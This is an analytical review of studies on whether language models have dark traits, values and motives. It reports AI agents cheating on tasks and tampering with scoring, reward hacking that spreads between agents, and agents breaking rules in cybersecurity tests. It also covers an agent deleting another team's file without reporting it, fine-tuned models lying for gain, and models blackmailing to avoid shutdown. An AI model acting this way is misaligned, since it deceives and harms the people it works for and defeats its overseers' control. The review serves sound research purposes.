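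The empathy results resembled those in people. On the affective dissonance scale, where lower scores mean more callousness, the untrained models averaged 4.64 out of 5 and the Machiavellian versions 2.39. Cognitive empathy was unchanged in the Machiavellian versions and rose from 3.62 to 4.16 in the narcissistic ones. If the models had simply learned to give worse answers to everything, their cognitive empathy would presumably have fallen too. They may still have been reproducing a familiar kind of fictional villain, who reads people well but doesn't care about them.

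In the deception game, lying benefited the model at another player's expense. Untrained models lied 1.03 times out of three on average, and the combined dark versions lied 1.44 times. The narcissistic versions lied most, at 1.62. Lulla and colleagues compare this with the link between narcissism and lying in their human sample, but the comparison is weak because the human data hardly predicted narcissism.

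In the incongruent dilemmas, causing harm prevents a greater harm, as when injuring one person saves several. In the congruent ones, the harm is unacceptable by either standard, such as injuring someone to save a little money. The combined dark versions endorsed harm in 44.3% of congruent dilemmas, compared with 22.3% for untrained models, and in 71.9% of incongruent ones, compared with 49.6%.

We can use these figures to ask what changed. The dilemmas follow a design by the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski, who separate a respondent's weight on outcomes (*U*) from a general reluctance to do harm (*D*). If *C* and *I* are the shares of harmful actions that the respondent rejects in congruent and incongruent dilemmas, then:

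*U* = *C* − *I*

*D* = *I*/(1 − *U*)

For the untrained models, *C* is 0.777 and *I* is 0.504, so *U* (the weight on outcomes) is about 0.27 and *D* (the reluctance to do harm) is about 0.69. For the combined dark versions, *U* is about 0.28 and *D* about 0.39. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over all the models, but it suggests that the reluctance to do harm fell by nearly half while the weight on outcomes stayed about the same. In the Machiavellian versions, which endorsed harm in 54.0% of congruent and 71.2% of incongruent dilemmas, *U* also fell, to about 0.17. Lulla and colleagues describe these versions as strategically flexible about morals, but a good strategist should pay attention to whether the harm achieves anything, and the lower *U* suggests that these versions did so less than the untrained models.

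A habit of saying yes would also raise both percentages, but this explanation is less likely here because half of the training answers expressed agreement and half expressed disagreement.

The study shows that a small amount of training on self-descriptions can affect answers to moral questions and choices in a game. Lulla and colleagues point out that the training data never instructed the models to deceive anyone. But it did include agreeing that one would cheat if there was little chance of getting caught, and rejecting the idea that honesty is always the best policy. Those answers are fairly close to lying for money, which makes the effect less surprising. A system prompt also described the models' purpose as simulating personality profiles, so the result may be closer to a well-learned persona than to a change in default character. The trained models also became worse at following ordinary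 instructions, so their behavior is limited evidence of how a capable agent with dark traits would behave.

### Three traits or one?

If Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy are separate traits in a model, training it on one should mainly raise its score for that trait. The table gives the average scores of the untrained and trained models on the Short Dark Triad, which is scored from 1 to 5.

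| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Lulla and colleagues' training seems to have raised a single dark factor. All four trained versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait they were trained on. This is not conclusive by itself, because the untrained models also scored highest on Machiavellianism, but the changes from the untrained scores also suggest a single factor. Every version rose most on psychopathy, and training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy more than training on psychopathy did. On average, training on a single trait raised that trait by 1.32 points and each of the other two by 1.16, so about seven eighths of the effect was not specific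 to the trait.

Narcissism was a partial exception. Training on it raised narcissism slightly more than training on either of the other traits did, and raised the other traits less. But the scores varied widely around these averages, so the difference could be due to chance.

Psychologists who believe in a common dark core in people could see this as support, but the questionnaires overlap in content. The narcissism items include finding it easy to manipulate people, which would fit equally well in a test for Machiavellianism, so some spillover would occur even if the traits were separate.

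The factor may also be broader than what psychologists mean by a dark core. Lulla and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on insecure computer code or incorrect answers made models harmful in unrelated ways. That training data contained no vanity or callousness. Perhaps models learn a general idea of a bad character, and many kinds of bad example can bring it out. If so, the three Dark Triad scores would all measure the same thing, and a simpler test could replace them.

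### Cheating by AI agents

Researchers measure dark traits to predict harmful behaviour, some of which they can now observe directly. The security company Gray Swan keeps a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

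The 20 models cheated at very different rates. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. By contrast, Zierahn and colleagues found that Big Five scores hardly differed between models. The two studies used different models and kinds of measurement. Even so, today's models differ a lot in at least one way that matters, and Big Five questionnaires are unlikely to reveal it.

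It is natural to interpret these differences as differences in character. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes the claim that a model that cheats when little is at stake may behave worse when the stakes are higher. Some support comes from Anthropic research from August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

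The situation also strongly affects whether agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In one set-up, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those next to a cheating agent cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

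These results show that one model can behave like an honest worker or a habitual cheat depending on what it has just seen. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In psychologists' terms, this looks more like a temporary state than a trait. The results don't rule out lasting differences between models, though, since people also behave worse in bad company and some are easier to corrupt than others.

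### Does a dark trait explain cheating or rename it?

Calling Gemini 3.8 Flash Machiavellian doesn't explain why it cheats if the only evidence that it is Machiavellian is that it cheats.

The label would begin to explain something if a separate measure of the trait predicted cheating in advance. If one dark trait lies behind many failures, the models that cheat most should also tend to flatter and manipulate users most, just as talkative people tend to be assertive. Gray Swan already publishes results for sycophancy and for dark patterns, which are manipulative design tricks. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns. Researchers could calculate the correlations across models, but 20 models would give only a rough estimate. An observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77.

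Such correlations could also arise without a dark trait. A weaker model may cheat because it can't do the task properly, and be more sycophantic because it is worse at judging when a user is wrong. Or one developer may have put more work into removing all of these faults. To add anything, a dark trait would have to predict misbehaviour better than a model's general ability and its developer do.

Models that cheat the same amount can also reason about it differently. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, studied cheating in cybersecurity tests, counting any action that the rules prohibited or that went outside the permitted scope. It did not prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised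 the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable.

In a person, the first pattern would suggest weak self-control and the second a tendency toward self-justification. Self-justifying beliefs are part of the definition of the dark factor D, whereas weak self-control belongs mainly to low conscientiousness. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour, so we shouldn't diagnose either model from this. But the two patterns may need different remedies, and a single darkness score would not distinguish them. Stating the rules more firmly might work on a model that invents exceptions, but would probably do less for one that already identifies its behaviour as a violation.

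The agent that deleted another team's file is equally hard to classify. It disregarded other people's interests, which fits a dark trait. It was also careless, which fits low conscientiousness, and it left out something its users would want to know, which fits low Honesty-Humility. Neither grandiosity nor pleasure in causing harm is needed to explain what it did.

### Would low agreeableness or low Honesty-Humility do as well?

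A dark trait that predicts misbehaviour might still be redundant, because a Big Five or HEXACO score could predict the misbehaviour just as well. The overlap seems to be large in models. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play personas with high or low levels of particular traits, agreeableness correlated strongly and negatively with the dark traits. The dark traits also correlated strongly with one another, and both patterns were stronger than in people. Fitz and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's dark trait scores by prompting for low agreeableness, though their prompt also mentioned dishonesty.

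Both results come from assigned personas, so they may show only that models have learned a stereotype that unpleasant people are unpleasant in every way. There is weak evidence that agreeableness is not enough to describe default characters. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' agreeableness scores rose but their sycophancy hardly changed. This is not surprising, since an agreeable character could easily be a flatterer.

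Low Honesty-Humility is a stronger competitor to dark traits, because its fairness and sincerity facets are very close to what Gray Swan's cheating test measures. Dark traits might add more to predictions of cruelty or the deliberate exploitation of a vulnerable user, where a lack of honesty is only part of the problem.

Lee et al., Popa et al. and Lulla et al. did not measure what dark traits add to the prediction of behaviour. TRAIT includes agreeableness, but Lee et al. did not test whether the dark scores predicted anything beyond agreeableness. Popa et al. used only the dark items. Lulla et al. describe the dark core as a mixture of low agreeableness and low Honesty-Humility, but did not measure either trait in their models.

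Simply adding dark scores to a comparison of today's models might not settle the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating rates across 20 models correlate at −0.50 with agreeableness and 0.55 with a dark trait, and that the two traits correlate at −0.90 with each other. By the formula for incremental validity, the dark trait would raise *R*² by:

(0.55 − 0.45)² / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.05

In a sample of 20, adding a column of random numbers would raise it by about 0.04 on average. The more closely two traits overlap, the more models it takes to tell them apart. Many models are closely related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

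Researchers could learn more from an experiment. They could train separate copies of one model on answers that express low agreeableness, low Honesty-Humility or a dark trait, using the same number of answers for each, and then compare how often the copies lie, cheat and endorse harm. If low Honesty-Humility produced the same misbehaviour as the dark traits, there would be little reason to keep the darker names. If only the copies trained on dark traits accepted a worse outcome for themselves to hurt someone, the dark traits would add something that the milder scales miss.

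## What do values add?

Researchers use dark traits to identify characters that do harm, but many of a chatbot's hard choices are between two good things. Suppose an employer sets up a chatbot to answer questions about pay and benefits, and discourages it from giving opinions on severance offers. An employee who is about to lose her job pastes in her offer and asks for a frank opinion on whether to sign. The chatbot can tell her the offer looks poor, or explain the terms and suggest that she see a lawyer.

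A Big Five profile doesn't predict whether the model will give the frank answer or keep to the rule. Agreeableness favours helping the employee, conscientiousness favours keeping to the rule, and a model can score highly on both. Comparing the two scores doesn't help, because each shows where the model stands relative to other respondents, not which goal it puts first. A ranking of values does give a prediction, which may be wrong but can be tested. A model that ranks self-direction (here, the employee's freedom to make an informed decision) above conformity should give the frank answer, and a model with the opposite ranking should keep to the rule.

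### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's ten values form a circle. The table lists them in order, and the last value is next to the first.

| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs |
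| Conservation | Conformity | Avoiding actions that break rules or upset expectations |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status and control over people and resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success through showing competence |
| Between two groups | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
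| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. Schwartz (2022) explains in *Understanding values* that the consequences of acting on one value fit some of the other values and conflict with the rest. People can care about both power and universalism, but they have to pursue them through different acts, at different times. A later version of the theory, which Schwartz developed with Vecchione, Davidov and colleagues, divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

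A simple formula captures the idea. If θᵢ is the position of value *i* on the circle, as an angle, and φ is the direction a person leans in, then:

importance of value *i* = *a* + *b*·cos(θᵢ − φ)

Here *a* is the person's average rating and *b* is how strongly they lean. If the ten values were evenly spaced, 36° apart, someone who leaned towards self-direction would rate it *b* above their average, its two neighbours 0.81*b* above, and the opposite value *b* below. Individuals' ratings fit this pattern much less closely, but large samples roughly show it.

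If a model has values in Schwartz's sense, it should trade opposing values off against each other as well as rank them plausibly. For example, whatever raises self-direction should tend to lower conformity.

Researchers usually subtract a respondent's average answer from each of their scores first. This helps with response bias, since a habit of choosing high numbers raises every score and the average by the same amount, *b*′:

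(*v*ᵢ + *b*′) − (*v̄* + *b*′) = *v*ᵢ − *v̄*

But it also makes the scores add up to zero, which creates some negative correlations even in random data. With ten equally variable values, the correlations between them average −0.11. Evidence for the circle therefore has to show that the values opposed in the data are the ones the circle places opposite each other.

### Do models trade off opposites?

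In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models. They had each model fill in a 57-item values questionnaire hundreds of times, using five kinds of prompt. They then mapped the 19 values, placing those with strongly correlated answers close together, and compared this map with one based on 53,472 people. The table gives the range of mismatches across models and temperatures, where 0 would be a perfect match.

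| Prompt | Mismatch with the human map |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42–0.92 |
| Answer as someone with a given name | 0.12–0.71 |
| Answer as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Answer as a character the model has invented | 0.22–0.58 |
| Answer as someone who holds a given value | 0.10–0.23 |

In the last condition, each prompt mentioned only one value, for example by describing a person devoted to "obeying all rules and laws". The models also gave high scores to values near the named one on the circle, and gave the lowest scores to those on the far side. Averaged over the named values, the scores followed a curve close to the cosine in the formula.

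This is good evidence that models know how people's values relate to each other, but it reveals little about their default character, because the prompts assigned a persona. When given only the questionnaire, models either gave almost the same answers every time or answered items about the same value differently. Rozen and colleagues conclude that we can't treat a model as an individual with coherent priorities.

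Only the inconsistent answers support that conclusion. Someone with perfectly stable values would also give the same answers 300 times, apart from a few slips. We can't detect a trade-off between values unless the answers vary, and correlations between slips are meaningless.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) uses a test that forces trade-offs. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from highest to lowest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with only eight in the top one, so nobody could rate everything as important. Twelve models each ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, giving 240 rankings.

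The people fell into three groups, which emphasised protecting others, civic decency, and liberty with accountability. The models' rankings matched this structure weakly. On an index where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 0.37, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.07 or less. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so Zheng and colleagues could not calculate a structure for them.

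The comparison with people has a similar flaw to the questionnaire-only test. The human structure comes from differences between people, while each model's structure comes from random differences between its own runs. A simpler comparison avoids this by correlating a model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it matched best. These correlations were also weak, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. Perhaps the task was too hard, since the models had to put 140 statements in order in a single reply. GPT-5.1's average rankings also changed a lot when the researchers paraphrased the prompt. The rankings before and after correlated at only 0.10 at zero temperature and 0.30 at the higher one, though the researchers ran each wording only three times.

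### Which values come out on top?

Most studies find that models rank values in a similar order. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement. People in most cultures also put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so this ranking is not very distinctive.

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) replaced abstract questionnaire items with 520 replies, written by GPT-4o, to queries that people had sent to chatbots, an advice column or an online forum. Ratings by 681 people showed which values and traits went with which replies. Song and colleagues' test of everyday replies also used people's ratings this way. The researchers then asked 44 models how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and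 low on power, achievement and tradition.

The method ties the items to people who hold a value, not to a researcher's guess about which value a text expresses. But only about 46 people rated each reply, and the study counted any statistically significant correlation stronger than 0.3. With so few raters, a correlation this large arises by chance about 4% of the time. Across 520 replies and ten values, chance alone could produce roughly 220 of the 549 links the study found between replies and values.

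In a rough comparison based on the study's counts, the replies people identified with were related to their values about as often (549 of 5,200 possible links, or 10.6%) as to their Big Five traits (287 of 2,600, or 11.0%). These counts give no reason to prefer values, but values and traits may still be related to different replies, in which case measuring both would help.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report rather different results in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. In September they compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey, an international survey on subjects such as religion, politics and work. Each model answered 242 of the survey's questions in 625 imagined settings that varied factors such as economic pressure and social hierarchy. The researchers decided which of Schwartz's values each question related to and converted the answers into ten scores.

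The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. Models classed as closed-source were on average 0.98 from the human mean, while the typical distance between people was 0.53. About half of the models in the main comparison also varied less than people within any country. Most leading models were closest to a type found in about one person in ten, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

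This is hard to reconcile with the studies that put power near the bottom. A model can be far from even the nearest human type, so it may resemble that type in stimulation but not in power. The survey's questions were also not designed to measure Schwartz's values, and the scores depend on how Zhang and colleagues assigned questions to values. Until somebody gives the same models both tests, anyone who reports that a model ranks power low should state how power was measured.

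### Forcing a choice

Predicting the choice in the severance example requires a ranking that predicts choices between two particular values. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, had eight models make such choices for all 45 pairs of Schwartz's values, in seven fields such as medicine, business and defence. For each set of conditions, the model invented five dilemmas and chose a side in each. Four models chose universalism most often, and the other four chose security. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose universalism in 92.2% of the cases where it was an option, and chose power, which lies opposite universalism on Schwartz's circle, in 5.3% of the cases where power was an option.

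When Lee repeated some of the prompts three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 92–99% of the time. All five dilemmas for a given set of conditions led to the same choice only 57–69% of the time. This sounds unstable, but requiring five out of five is strict. If a model has a probability *p* of choosing its usual value in each dilemma, the probability that all five agree is:

*p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁵

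For *p* = 0.9, this is 0.59. We would therefore expect full agreement in 57–69% of cases from models that follow their usual preference about nine times in ten.

The models also differed a good deal. In defence dilemmas, Grok 4.1 Fast chose power 65.9% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 11.9%. Big Five questionnaires showed hardly any differences between the 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested, so value choices may be more useful to a buyer comparing models. But each model wrote its own dilemmas, so Grok and Claude faced different choices. The options also openly corresponded to named values, so a model could pick "universalism" because it sounds better than "power".

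### From stated values to actions

A model that picks the better-sounding value may not act on it. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested this in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, using 56 of Schwartz's more specific values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 situations that each paired a country with a topic such as work or health. Each model first stated whether it agreed with a value, then separately chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rejected social power when asked about health in Nigeria, but chose the action that expressed it.

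Across the seven models, the statement and the action disagreed in 14–19% of 7,392 cases. This probably understates the problem, because models agreed with most values and usually chose the matching action, so many pairs would match by luck. The study's main measure therefore concentrates on the values a model rejected:

F1 = 2*B* / (2*B* + *M*)

*B* is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both in words and in its choice of action, and *M* is the number of mismatches. Random answers would score about 0.3. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18. So most models' statements gave some information about their choices but didn't reliably predict them.

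The models also differed in the direction of their mismatches. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value but chose against it 903 times, and rejected a value but chose an action that expressed it 203 times. GPT-3.5 Turbo's mismatches were almost all of the second kind, so a single correction for insincerity would not fit both models.

Some of the gap may come from the labels. GPT-4o-mini's choice for "social power" at work in India was to delegate tasks and hold a team to deadlines, which many people would call ordinary management. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of the actions and judged 88% correct, and a 12% error rate could account for many of the mismatches. The models also only chose between two described actions, and nobody observed them managing a team.

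Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used a Claude model to identify the values Claude expressed in about 308,000 real conversations from one week. The study identified more than 3,000 values, and the most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Others depended on the subject, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in answers about disputed events. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in about 28% of conversations and strongly resisted them in about 3%.

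Unlike questionnaires, these conversations involved real users, but it is hard to rank Claude's values by how often they appear. Professionalism may be common because people bring an assistant work to do, and a firmly held value will look unimportant if it is rarely at stake. The cases where Claude resisted a user are more informative, because Claude gave up some helpfulness for another value. However, a Claude model did the labelling, and it may describe Claude's replies in the terms Claude would use.

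### Are the preferences coherent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did without a list of values. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, across hundreds of outcomes, and checked whether one number for each outcome could explain the choices. If μ is the average strength of preference for an outcome and σ² is how much it fluctuates, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

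P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number. Suppose the denominator is always 1, and a model chooses *x* over *y* 84% of the time and *y* over *z* 84% of the time. Each gap is then about 1, so the gap between *x* and *z* is about 2, and the model should choose *x* over *z* about 98% of the time. A model that often chooses *z* over *x* instead has circular preferences, and no set of numbers will fit them.

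The formula fitted larger models better. The fitted numbers also implied some disturbing preferences. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value the lives of people from some countries above those of others.

The results on human lives drew a good deal of criticism. A forced choice doesn't let a model answer that two lives matter equally, so a slight lean caused by wording can make it appear to value one more than the other. The researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, which makes a model that always picks the first option appear indifferent when it has only shown response bias. Coherence may also reflect knowledge more than motivation. A capable model can work out which outcomes people generally consider better and answer accordingly, which would produce a consistent ranking even if the model never acted on it.

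Some of these objections also apply to Lee's study, though Lee did vary the stories. A value system requires coherent choices, but a model that is good at taking tests could make such choices without having a value system.

### Teaching a model the reasons

If values affect how a model behaves, teaching it values should change what it does in situations its training didn't cover. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who wanted to stop older Claude models from doing things like blackmail in fictional tests. In one test, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut the agent down and is having an affair.

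Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. With new answers in which the assistant discussed its ethical reasons more often, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The assistant avoided the bad action in both sets of training examples, so the discussion of reasons seems to explain the larger drop.

In a third set of examples, which was less like the test, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on these examples worked as well as the best training on test-like cases, with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did best overall on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus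 4.5.

In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from it, which *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so the topic of the advice was not enough by itself. The difference fits the idea that the model learned principles, but the rewritten replies were probably better in other ways too.

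Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, separated reasons from behaviour more cleanly. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers about politics. Both had learned the same cheese preferences but generalised them according to the reasons in their documents.

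In a more serious test, the same method cut harmful actions by an email agent from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Explaining the values behind five rules helped, but so did using the same amount of text to add more detailed rules. Explanations were better at stopping a model from misinterpreting its own rules to justify harm. In one of the models, such misinterpretation fell from 20% of cases to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found, in small-scale experiments, that training on the reason for a behaviour generalised better than training on examples alone.

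### Should developers shape values instead of traits?

These experiments show that reasons can help, but they compare reasons with examples of good behaviour, not values with traits. None of them compared a model trained to be agreeable and conscientious with a copy trained to rank benevolence above power. Han and colleagues found that a short instruction to be agreeable hardly changed models' sycophancy, but a fair comparison would use as much text and care as Anthropic put into its advice examples.

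Kutasov and colleagues also used material that looks a lot like trait training. Some of their fictional stories showed an AI staying calm in difficult conversations, managing self-criticism and setting boundaries. A psychologist would call much of this low neuroticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked. Their most successful methods taught a whole character, including its reasons and temperament, so we can't tell which part made the difference.

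Such training doesn't always carry over, either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about badly behaved AIs made a model worse in situations close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agents, documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs gave much the same results. In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, the improvements survived later training. The two companies used different models and documents, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

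Kutasov and colleagues call aligning superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem" and say it remains to be seen whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. They arrived at the advice examples after trying many alternatives, and tested them mainly on a few kinds of dilemma. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer failures by leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

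A model could also learn to recite its values without adopting them. Kutasov and colleagues tested this and found that models which remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach them a text. But the models gave different answers when asked what *Claude* believes and what *they* believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the blackmail tests, showed this difference.

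## What do motives and beliefs add?

A ranking of values shows which goals an agent tends to put first, but not why it takes a particular action. Suppose a company uses two AI agents to fix bugs, and both reliably deliver code that passes the company's tests. One wants the program to work, and the other wants the tests to pass. They look equally conscientious until someone accidentally gives them permission to edit the tests. The second agent can now get what it wants without fixing anything, while editing the tests wouldn't help the first get a working program. Knowing an agent's motive therefore helps predict what it will do when it gets a new way to reach its goal.

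The prediction also depends on what the agent believes. Say that passing the tests is worth 10 points to an agent, and getting caught editing them costs it 50. Honest work passes 60% of the time, so it is worth 6 points on average. If the agent thinks its chance of getting caught is *q*, then:

value of editing the tests = 10 − 50*q*

An agent that puts *q* at 2% expects 9 points from editing the tests, so it cheats. One that puts *q* at 20% expects 0 points, so it works honestly, although it wants the same thing. Its behaviour is then the same as that of the agent that wants a working program. To infer an agent's motives from its behaviour, we have to assume something about its beliefs, and to infer its beliefs, we have to assume something about its motives.

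### Asking models how motivated they are

The simplest way to study a model's motives is to ask the model about them. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly old models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 1 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, got low ones. When the researchers asked again, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88.

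The models also rated five components of their motivation. Interest, challenge and value formed a "want" factor, while confidence and lack of fear formed an "able" factor. The two factors overlapped substantially, with a correlation of 0.66, and a single dimension captured about 76% of the variance in the five ratings. Much of what the models reported may have been a general attitude for or against a task.

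In separate sessions, the models chose one of two tasks to do and tended to pick the one they had rated higher. By the study's fitted curves, GPT-4o would choose a task it had rated 10 points higher about 75% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B would do so about 55% of the time. The researchers stopped each answer before the work began, so the experiment shows which task a model picks but not whether it would persist with the task.

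The ratings also correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with how well the models did the tasks. GPT-4o, one of the five models, judged the work, though Gemini gave similar scores on average in early runs. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem, because the list included 169 that call for physical actions and 70 that a model should refuse on legal or ethical grounds. If a model gives such a task a low rating and then doesn't complete it, the rating may just reflect what the model can and can't do. For instance, if a task's feasibility correlated at 0.6 with both the ratings and the performance scores, those two would correlate at 0.36 even if motives played no part. A fairer test would calculate the correlation only among feasible tasks of one kind.

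Models may also be repeating what people find interesting. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to rate how motivated either a typical person or an AI would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the ratings for people and 0.39 with those for AI. Together, the two sets of human ratings explained 43% of the variance in the models' ratings. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, although a chatbot can't do that work and people expected such motivation only of humans.

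Borrowed associations could also explain the choices. If a model has learned that people prefer planning holidays to counting, it might rate planning a holiday higher and also choose it. To show that a model's ratings reveal something about the model, researchers would need to find that those ratings predict its choices better than the human ratings do.

The best reason for doubt comes from the study's own experiments with prompts. The researchers put short messages meant to raise or lower motivation before each task. The table shows GPT-4o's results, with performance scored from 1 to 7 and length measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces.

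| Message before the task | Motivation rating | Performance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 5.77 | 512 |
| A $1,000 reward | 92.5 | 5.48 | 461 |
| A possible loss of money | 94.5 | 5.64 | 598 |
| Punishment | 96.1 | 5.32 | 391 |
| The effort is futile | 85.8 | 5.52 | 482 |
| The task is meaningless | 67.0 | 5.16 | 305 |

The threat of punishment made GPT-4o's answers shorter and worse, when it should have produced the model's best work if the ratings measured something that drives effort. The effect was even stronger in Llama 3.1 8B, whose rating rose from 68 to 85 under the threat while its performance fell from 5.28 to 3.75. The message about futility slightly raised GPT-4o's rating, yet GPT-4o chose the task with that message only 25% of the time.

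Calling a task meaningless lowered effort in all five models, as Nahum and colleagues expected. But some of the effect of such messages may come from the models following instructions. The message about futility included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try.

The ratings are stable and partly predict which tasks a model will pick, but they predict effort poorly once the prompt changes. They also measure only how strong the motivation is. A rating of 90 for a coding task doesn't show whether the motive is to produce working code or to get a good score. Nahum and colleagues didn't give the models a trait questionnaire, so we don't yet know whether the ratings predict anything that the Big Five would miss.

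### Stories about pictures

Psychologists measure implicit motives, which people may not know they have, by counting themes in the stories people tell about ambiguous pictures. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 15 models, using seven pictures from the best-known set. Each model wrote 63 stories, every one in a new conversation.

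The researchers scored the stories on a scale of social understanding, which rates eight qualities from 1 to 7, including how well the storyteller grasps why people act as they do and how maturely the story handles aggression. The models averaged 6.2 to 6.4 on their three best qualities, which included understanding the causes of behaviour. Their lowest averages, between 4.9 and 5.5, were for handling aggression, self-esteem and moral commitment. The researchers did not score the stories for achievement, affiliation or power, the three motives that McClelland and colleagues studied.

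A low score for aggression doesn't show whether a model is aggressive. Developers train models not to produce hostile content, so the models may have avoided the subject, or they may be bad at writing about it. Dzega and colleagues point out that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

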